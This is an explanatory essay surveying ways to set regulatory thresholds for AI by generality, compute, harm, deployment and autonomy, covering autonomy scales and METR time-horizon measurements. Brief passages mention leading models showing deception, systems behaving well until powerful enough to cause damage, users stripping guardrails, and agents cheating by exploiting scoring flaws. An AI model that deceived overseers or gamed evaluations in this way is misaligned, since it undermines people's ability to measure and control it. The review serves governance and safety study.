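LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, proved by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. The proof groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply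 that share within a group. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly in practice. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors in a neural network may well share a cause. For example, a single error in what the network has learned about harm to vulnerable people could produce thousands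 of wrong answers. The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, which is plausible but untested.

The paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves experiments on the key assumptions to future work. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that a predictor could help in the short term by monitoring them.

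If Scientist AI works, it will be a serious counterexample to the single threshold, because it will be as general as the strongest agents but have no goals of its own. Regulators would have trouble recognising it, though. Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, so officials would probably have to inspect how the developer trained it. Someone could also still put the model in a scaffold and remove the guardrail. On this account, treating all highly capable general models as potential agents has little downside until a working version exists.

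### The incentive to grant autonomy

Gwern argues that people will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more. The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to approve it. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 5.5, and the person now accounts for about 91% of the time. Even an instant AI could only halve the original total. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

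The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit.

The other half of the argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which sources to consult will learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This matters less for thresholds, because many of these choices have no effect outside the computer. A chat model that decides how long to think before answering is an agent in Gwern's broad sense,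 but a person still has to act on the answer.

The economic argument is stronger, and Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default in Claude Code fits it well. But it applies to narrow systems too. One of Gwern's main examples is high-frequency trading, where if a person accounts for half the delay, speeding up the algorithm can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. If competition pushes narrow trading programs towards autonomy as hard as it pushes general models, general capability is a poor guide to where autonomy will appear.

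Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. A regulator choosing a threshold therefore influences the incentives it is trying to predict. For example, strict liability for autonomous systems could make human review worth the delay. Gwern gives regulators good reason to expect pressure towards autonomy, but not to assume that every general model will end up equally autonomous.

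### One trigger that regulators can measure

Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as the trigger because it tracks capability and developers can measure it easily and early. Under observed scaling laws, models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, which tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Cutting compute to avoid the rules generally produces a weaker model, and small companies usually fall below the threshold because large training runs are expensive.

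Outsiders can also check the figure. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 10,000 of these chips more than five weeks at full speed, and a company renting out that many would know about it.

Autonomy is much harder to use as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler reject the number of users for this purpose because nobody knows it before deployment, and the same reasoning would rule out permitted and observed autonomy. Autonomous capability has a similar problem, because evaluators can't measure it until they have a trained model.

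Compute is easy to measure, but that doesn't make it a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler would use it only as an initial filter and base safeguards on evaluations. They would rely partly on other rules to cover dangerous models trained with little compute. Their argument therefore supports using a single threshold to trigger scrutiny, but not to set every duty. Once evaluators are examining a model, there is little administrative reason not to test its autonomy separately.

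### Computation spent while a model runs

Training compute has become less reliable even as a first filter. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers can now improve results by using more computation when running a finished model (inference). For example, a reasoning model may work through a problem at length before it answers. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in the compute used for the main training run.

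Under that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It then performs like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, although a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have covered it. The estimates behind the rule range from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

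Many methods stop improving well before that point, even with more computation. Ord treats this as the main limit but expects it to ease, since OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Cost is another limit. With 100 times the inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so at first the gains might go to a few well-funded users working on a few important problems.

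A regulator could try to count inference compute as well, but the threshold would then depend on how people use a model. Ord describes the current approach as regulating dangerous objects instead of their dangerous uses, and counting inference would abandon that approach. It would also bring compute thresholds closer to measures of autonomy, because an agent that works alone for hours uses far more inference than a chat model answering one question. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an emerging view that training compute remains useful for screening but can't support a system of regulation on its own. The paper sorts the possible additions into ways to monitor, verify and enforce limits on models while they run.

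The simplest fix would be to lower the training threshold. By Ord's rule, allowing for 10,000 times more inference means lowering it by a factor of about 630, from 10^25 to roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That would cover many more models and much smaller developers, so the single threshold would lose much of its administrative appeal. Ord suggests the narrower alternative of keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Officials would then have to decide which models meet that description, and the rule would no longer depend on one number.

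## The case for thresholds based on specific harms or on deployment

Thresholds on generality, autonomy or training compute concern properties of the system, but their purpose is to prevent harm. Some writers would therefore limit the probability of a specific harm, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon. Others would set thresholds on deployment, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Under either approach, generality and autonomy matter only to the extent that they make harm more likely or severe.

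### Limits on named harms

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under one threshold they suggest, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A regulator would choose both numbers. The threshold would apply regardless of how general the system was or who approved its actions.

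Advocates of these thresholds see capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that can help design a toxin poses little risk if nobody who would misuse it has access, or if society has good defences. A threshold based on capability alone may therefore be too strict. Capability thresholds for different dangers can also be inconsistent, since nobody can directly compare a level of hacking skill with a level of biological knowledge. A limit on expected deaths would apply the same standard to both. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

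Koessler and colleagues would derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by using a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm. Suppose a regulator decides that no AI system may raise the annual chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points, and that one group attempts an attack each year. The group must succeed at five stages: planning, acquiring a pathogen, growing it, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. Without AI, it has a 10% chance of succeeding at each stage.

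| Help from the model | Chance of an attack | Increase (percentage points) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.001% | – | – |
| **Raises one stage to 50%** | 0.005% | 0.004 | Yes |
| **Raises two stages to 50%** | 0.025% | 0.024 | No |

With these invented numbers, the capability threshold would be the ability to give that much help at two stages. Evaluators could then test each new model for that ability without estimating the chance of an attack every time.

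### Why the numbers are hard to estimate

If the group's chance of success at each stage were 20% instead of 10%, a model that helped with only one stage would raise the chance of an attack by 0.048 percentage points, nearly five times the limit. Doubling the starting estimates makes the increase 12 times as large and reverses the decision.

Errors of that size are quite likely. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents to learn from and that nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce low estimates. Having separate assessors estimate each stage is a partial remedy, because no single assessor can then easily steer the total.

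Even with good data, a regulator would have to decide what to measure the increase against. If the baseline includes competitors' models, every company can argue that its own model adds little, although the models together may add a lot. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers already use inconsistent baselines, including comparisons with human performance. Other industries also have no agreed level of acceptable risk that a regulator could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

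Companies have found it easier to specify severity than likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further towards usable numbers. It bases thresholds for misuse on expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with large uncertainties. Data on biological risk were scarcer. For AI that automates AI research, the paper instead measures the increase in the rate of AI progress. This exception matters because research carried out by AI systems themselves is one of the areas where autonomy is most important. Regulators also have no past case of an AI system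 causing a catastrophe on its own to study, as they do with cyberattacks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no meaningful foundation. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI disasters can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to use such estimates to decide whether a company may release a model. The objection is weaker against limits on common harms such as fraud, because there are many past cases to count.

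### Why the setting matters

Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to scan social media for a company's employees, choose a target and write a persuasive email that tricks the target into revealing a password. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a marketing department might ask for much the same email. The model can't distinguish the two requests, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training.

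The same reasoning applies to accidents. *ARC: Autonomous Robotics Compliance* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its surroundings. A robot permitted to work alone in a warehouse isn't automatically permitted to work alone in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both.

A deployment threshold can still be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole sector such as insurance as high-risk, because an insurer might use AI to decide claims or only to turn scanned forms into text. The threshold has to depend on the task and on what the system may do without human approval, which requires some way of setting permissions.

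### From capability to permission

The ExxonMobil framework from Zheng and colleagues offers one such method. It caps an agent's permission level at the matching capability level, so a C1 agent can receive at most A1, a C2 agent at most A2, and so on.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Return a result when called, such as labels for an image | Run a single task when a person calls it |
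| **2** | Reason well enough to help people decide | Recommend actions that people carry out |
| **3** | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| **4** | Work out and complete the tasks needed to reach a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| **5** | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set in advance |

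The company's data-engineering agent finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A reviewer would take it through the framework as follows.

1. **Assess the capability of the whole system.** One component finds a gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each component is at C3, but together they can pursue the goal "find and fix data gaps", so the system is at C4.
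2. **Start from the highest permission available.** For a C4 system this is A4, which would let it start repair jobs without supervision.
3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** A bad repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The company won't accept this risk without supervision, so it rejects A4.
4. **Move down one level and decide again.** At A3, a supervisor approves consequential actions and can step in. Staff can check the results against independent data and reverse the repairs, so the company accepts A3.

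If the risk were unacceptable even at A1, the company would have to redesign the system. The company could also start at A2, where the system only recommends repairs, and move to A3 later without reassessing capability.

By contrast, an assistant that helps engineers run oil and gas wells is at C3 and so could operate at A3, but the company keeps it at A2. Its users can't check its conclusions against an independent record, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

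The third step largely determines the outcome, and the framework leaves it to the company's existing risk questionnaires. Two companies could follow the same procedure with the same agent and grant it different permissions because one tolerates more risk. This difference is reasonable when a company is managing its own software and bears most of the losses. A regulator protecting the public would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so it would still need something like Koessler and colleagues' risk thresholds.

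### Advice that becomes a decision

An agent at A2 only gives advice, but people may stop questioning the advice. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes credit-scoring programs that began as decision support and gradually took over the decisions as human reviewers deferred to them, although no one had formally changed the programs' permissions.

Engin and Hand would track three dimensions over a system's life. Decision authority is who makes the final choice, process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention, and accountability is who answers for the results. A fraud detector that scans every payment unsupervised but only flags suspicious ones for a person to review has high process autonomy and low decision authority. If the bank lets it block payments, its decision authority rises while its process autonomy stays the same, and it needs stronger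 safeguards. The ExxonMobil scale would record this as a move to a higher level, without showing which property had changed.

To detect a gradual shift, a hospital could record how often doctors override a diagnostic system. But overrides may fall because doctors have stopped checking or because the system has improved, so the hospital would also need to compare the system's recommendations with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. Engin and Hand acknowledge that nobody has standard ways to measure the three dimensions, and warn that changing the categories too often would leave companies unsure which rules apply.

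*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more definite scoring system for organisations that build their own agents. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including autonomy, the actions the agent can take, whether people can reverse them, how many people a failure would affect and how sensitive the data is. None of the dimensions measures how many kinds of task the agent can do. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does a rating at the top level of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale.

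| Type of agent | Autonomy score | Average of 12 scores | Tier | Scores of 3 include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous business agent** | 3 | 2.33 | High | Autonomy, memory, data sensitivity |
| **Robot or vehicle** | 3 | 1.92 | High | Autonomy, irreversible actions |
| **Decision-support tool** | 1 | 1.42 | High | Data sensitivity |
| **Transaction agent** | 2 | 1.25 | Medium | None |

Liu and colleagues describe these scores as illustrative. Their rules also use the average, but it can't change the tier, because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium-risk and any 3 makes it high-risk. They argue that the highest score should decide the tier because several safe features shouldn't cancel out one dangerous one. The Future of Life Institute's count, by contrast, puts a system with one strong property in its lowest regulated tier.

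The drawback is that many systems end up in the high-risk tier even though they need different safeguards. The tier includes both a tool that gives doctors advice based on patient records, which mainly needs data protection, and a fully autonomous business agent, which needs supervision. The 12 separate scores are more useful than the tier for choosing safeguards.

The transaction agent's rating also looks too low. Liu and colleagues include algorithmic trading in this category but give it 1 out of 3 for the actions it can take, which on their own scale means an agent can only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, so a trading program with that authority would be high-risk however narrow it was.

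### How much control to give up

Zheng and colleagues allow full delegation if an organisation can justify it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule it out. They argue that risks to people increase as users give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints.

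Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that privacy, security and safety become harder to protect as autonomy increases. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its owner, but it can also empty the account. Greater autonomy could both improve and reduce efficiency and usefulness. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is a plausible argument and not an experimental result.

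Their five levels range from a model whose output doesn't affect the program's next step to one that creates and runs new code. In between, the model may choose between paths, choose tools or decide whether to continue. The scale therefore measures how much developers have fixed in advance, not how closely anyone supervises the result. A program in which a model only chooses between "buy" and "sell" would be at the second level, even if it traded all night unsupervised. A programming agent that writes and runs code in an isolated test environment might reach the fifth, depending on how one reads "predefined constraints".

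Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. The case strongly supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it gives less support to a ban based on the ability to write code, since the warning computers could be dangerous without that ability.

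Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in control, but they don't think a person should approve every action. In most settings, they argue, either the reviewer ends up approving actions without scrutiny or the organization loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods such as monitoring, limited access to data and tools, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. A circuit breaker suits a trading program particularly well because it can halt trading when losses reach a set amount, whereas a person could never review each trade in time.

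### When permissions change or nobody controls them

Deployment thresholds depend on permissions, and permissions can change after release. For instance, Anthropic's switch to auto mode changed the default for many Claude Code users at once. Liu and colleagues would therefore require a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The robotics proposal would give a robot more autonomy only after supervised hours and a low rate of human intervention. Both methods require deployers to keep records. A regulator can't inspect every user's settings, but it could review the defaults that a few large developers choose.

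Governments can also set some permissions directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether official documents restrict agents' permissions or use of tools and require human oversight or authorisation for high-risk operations.

Limiting an agent's permissions only helps if the agent can't get around the limits. ExxonMobil's data agent has technical limits on what it can access and how many times it can repeat a process, and it leaves a record that nobody can alter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls like these to remain workable as AI becomes more capable, partly because organisations will test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

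Testing on minor tasks would fail if a system behaved well until it had enough power to do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem for developers to detect and fix. If they are wrong about that, permission levels will offer the least protection against the most capable systems. A capability threshold is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on the permissions holding.

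The risk also depends on who uses the model. A terrorist who wants instructions for making a weapon doesn't need an autonomous agent, because the terrorist will carry out the steps. A model that stays at A2 could therefore still contribute to a catastrophe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that current capability thresholds set out what developers should do as models improve but give little guidance on who may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same tests to assign tiers of access, so that a vetted security company might get hacking tools that an anonymous customer could not.

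Permissions and access tiers work poorly for a model that anyone can download, because it has no single deployer and each user can choose its tools and level of supervision. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting such models would gain at most a few months, since the models are only that far behind the most capable closed ones. They would invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. These defences would work whichever model an attacker used.

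Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires many organisations to act together, that the US government has a poor record of organising such efforts, and that poorly defended institutions will be at real risk during the transition. A few extra months to prepare could therefore be valuable, and they also say that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

Developers also can't use resilience to decide when to hold a model back. Publishing a downloadable model's weights is the last deployment decision the developer controls, so a limit on expected harm would have to apply before then. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for this by including the conditions of a model's release in its estimates of risk. The developer would have to consider every permission a user might later grant the model, and therefore assess what it could do without human help.

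## How autonomy is measured

A threshold on autonomy needs a measurement that doesn't rise just because a system becomes more skilled or learns to do more kinds of tasks. The simple trading program is a good test case because a measure of autonomy alone should give it a high score despite its single, mediocre skill. Researchers have tried rating scales, inspections of agents' code, tests on long tasks and records of how people use agents. Skill and generality affect some of these measures much more than others.

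### Rating scales

Engineers were rating autonomy decades before language models existed. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale describing how a person and a computer share a decision. The levels below are from a widely used later version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| **1** | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
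| **2** | Lists all the possible actions |
| **3** | Narrows the list to a few |
| **4** | Suggests one action |
| **5** | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| **6** | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| **7** | Acts, then always tells the person |
| **8** | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| **9** | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| **10** | Decides everything and ignores the person |

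The scale measures autonomy separately from skill and generality, because a system's level doesn't depend on how hard the decision is or how well the computer makes it. A trading program that reports only when its owner checks is at level 8, while a highly capable chat model that recommends a single trade is at level 4.

Its weakness is that it rates one decision at a time. A programming agent makes hundreds of decisions during a job, and it may need approval to delete a file but not to read one. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed separate ratings for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate ratings are more accurate, but they give a regulator several numbers for each system.

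The best-known autonomy scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system can operate. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over on request. At level 4, the car handles its own failures.

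On SAE's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car drives without needing a person to take over, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A level 5 car has no such limits. Moving from level 3 to level 4 removes the need for a person to be ready to take over, but moving from level 4 to level 5 only increases the range of conditions, so the top of the scale measures generality. For example, a driverless shuttle that follows one fixed loop is at level 4, and it would have to become far more general to reach level 5, though it already has no driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which derives from SAE's, has the same feature. A regulator could avoid the problem by recording the operational design domain separately from the level of human involvement.

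### Rating the user's role

Feng and colleagues based their five levels on what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | Microsoft Copilot |
| **2** | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
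| **3** | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but can't take over directly | Gemini Deep Research |
| **4** | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and signs off on consequential actions | Devin, a programming agent |
| **5** | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

An agent can work at different levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a payments program. If the programmer approves every action, Claude Code proposes an edit and waits, and the programmer can accept it, rewrite it or take over the job. That is roughly level 2. If the programmer switches on full auto-approval, Claude Code edits the files, runs the tests and stops only when it needs something it lacks, such as a password. That is roughly level 4.

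Other raters might place the first setting at a different level. Approval before every action is one of the controls Feng and colleagues require at level 1, but at that level the user also does the planning, which Claude Code does itself. Their levels combine who plans, who approves and who can take over, and a product can change one of these without changing the others.

The scale also doesn't account for automatic checks. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI that makes the initial request. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode didn't make the request, so its reviews don't count as user involvement. An agent with a strict automatic reviewer could get the same rating as one with no reviewer.

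Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The certifier would then run private tests, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the environment. Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. A certificate for Claude Code would probably have to state level 4, because any user can turn on auto-approval. A lower level would make sense only if the developer or the user's employer prevented users from turning it on.

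Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of help a level 4 user would give, then the kind a level 3 user would give, and so on until the agent passes.

This procedure makes the measurement depend on skill again. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and two agents have identical permissions. One scores 85% alone, so it is at level 5. The other scores 60% alone and 82% with help when it gets stuck, so it is at level 4. The agents differ only in skill. A trading program that never asks for help but loses money might never pass, however much help it got. The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, but a certifier needs to know what the agent will do without help, whether or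 not it succeeds.

### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the agent's orchestration code instead of running the agent. This code passes messages between the language model, its tools and its user. Their pilot covered ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes, two for the agent's possible impact (actions and environment) and three for human oversight.

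| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated lower / middle / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| **Environment** | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| **Orchestration** | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on the number of steps | 2 / 5 / 3 |
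| **Human in the loop** | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| **Observability** | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

The ratings come from specific settings. For example, AutoGen lets a developer set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never", which match the three ratings for keeping a human in the loop. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, but Composio's developers consistently turned off the protected container in which AutoGen runs code by default.

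The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for keeping a human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The paper reports in its discussion that no application received the lower rating for observability, but lists five that did in its results.

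Code inspection separates autonomy from skill better than an assisted evaluation does. An application would get the same rating with a weak model as with a strong one, because the raters look only at the surrounding code. Generality still affects the ratings somewhat, since an agent that can run any code gets the highest rating for actions largely because it can do so many things. Actions and environment are closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. Orchestration and human involvement measure independence best of the five, and the raters also agreed most on these two. A trading program would score high on both if it had no limit on its number of steps and never consulted its owner.

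However, code doesn't show how an agent behaves or how carefully its user supervises it. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, a person has to respond to one component while the others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't settle whether an agent that asks for approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after several searches. It probably depends on which actions need approval. Some of the ten applications are platforms on which users build their own agents, so the platform's code only partly determines how autonomous those agents are. The method is promising for screening many agents cheaply, but ten open-source applications are too few to show that it would work as a legal test. A regulator would also need access to the code of commercial products.

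### Testing agents on long tasks

Tests of what agents can do alone are more common than code inspection. METR introduced the best known, its time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes how it works in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically.
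2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours make it a two-hour task. METR has to estimate the length of some tasks.
3. It connects the model to a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and checks the results for cheating.
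4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon, and does the same for 80%.

For example, suppose an agent gets the results below. The curve 1 / (1 + *t*/120), where *t* is the human time in minutes, fits them closely.

| Human time | Agent's success rate | Success rate on the curve |
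|---|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | 90% | 89% |
| **30 minutes** | 78% | 80% |
| **1 hour** | 68% | 67% |
| **2 hours** | 50% | 50% |
| **4 hours** | 33% | 33% |
| **8 hours** | 20% | 20% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. The gap is realistic, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon matters more when deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, though an 80% success rate is still far too low for dangerous work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

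On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Doing 1,000 one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a user could split the work into independent pieces.

### Current figures

By November 2026, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) cites these figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A 40-hour working week would be about eight times the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of the year.

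The estimates have become less precise as they have grown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explained that part of the problem was that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

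Cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, makes the estimates less reliable. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

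The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model measured at 16 hours could really be at 7 or 37. A regulator could therefore use time horizons to anticipate when stricter rules will be needed, but should be wary of a legal duty that starts at exactly 16 hours.

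Doubling the time a task takes humans also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

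METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and horizons vary between domains. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. A model with a week-long horizon on software tasks may still need close supervision on work that cannot be checked automatically.

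### What a time horizon combines

METR states that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Completing a long task alone takes skill and persistence as well as independence. Suppose three agents fail the same eight-hour programming task. The first doesn't know how to use the database. The second knows how, but loses track of the goal halfway through and stops. The third could do the whole task, but stops to ask which of two designs the user prefers and gets no answer. METR's method would count all three as failures, although only the third failed because it sought human direction.

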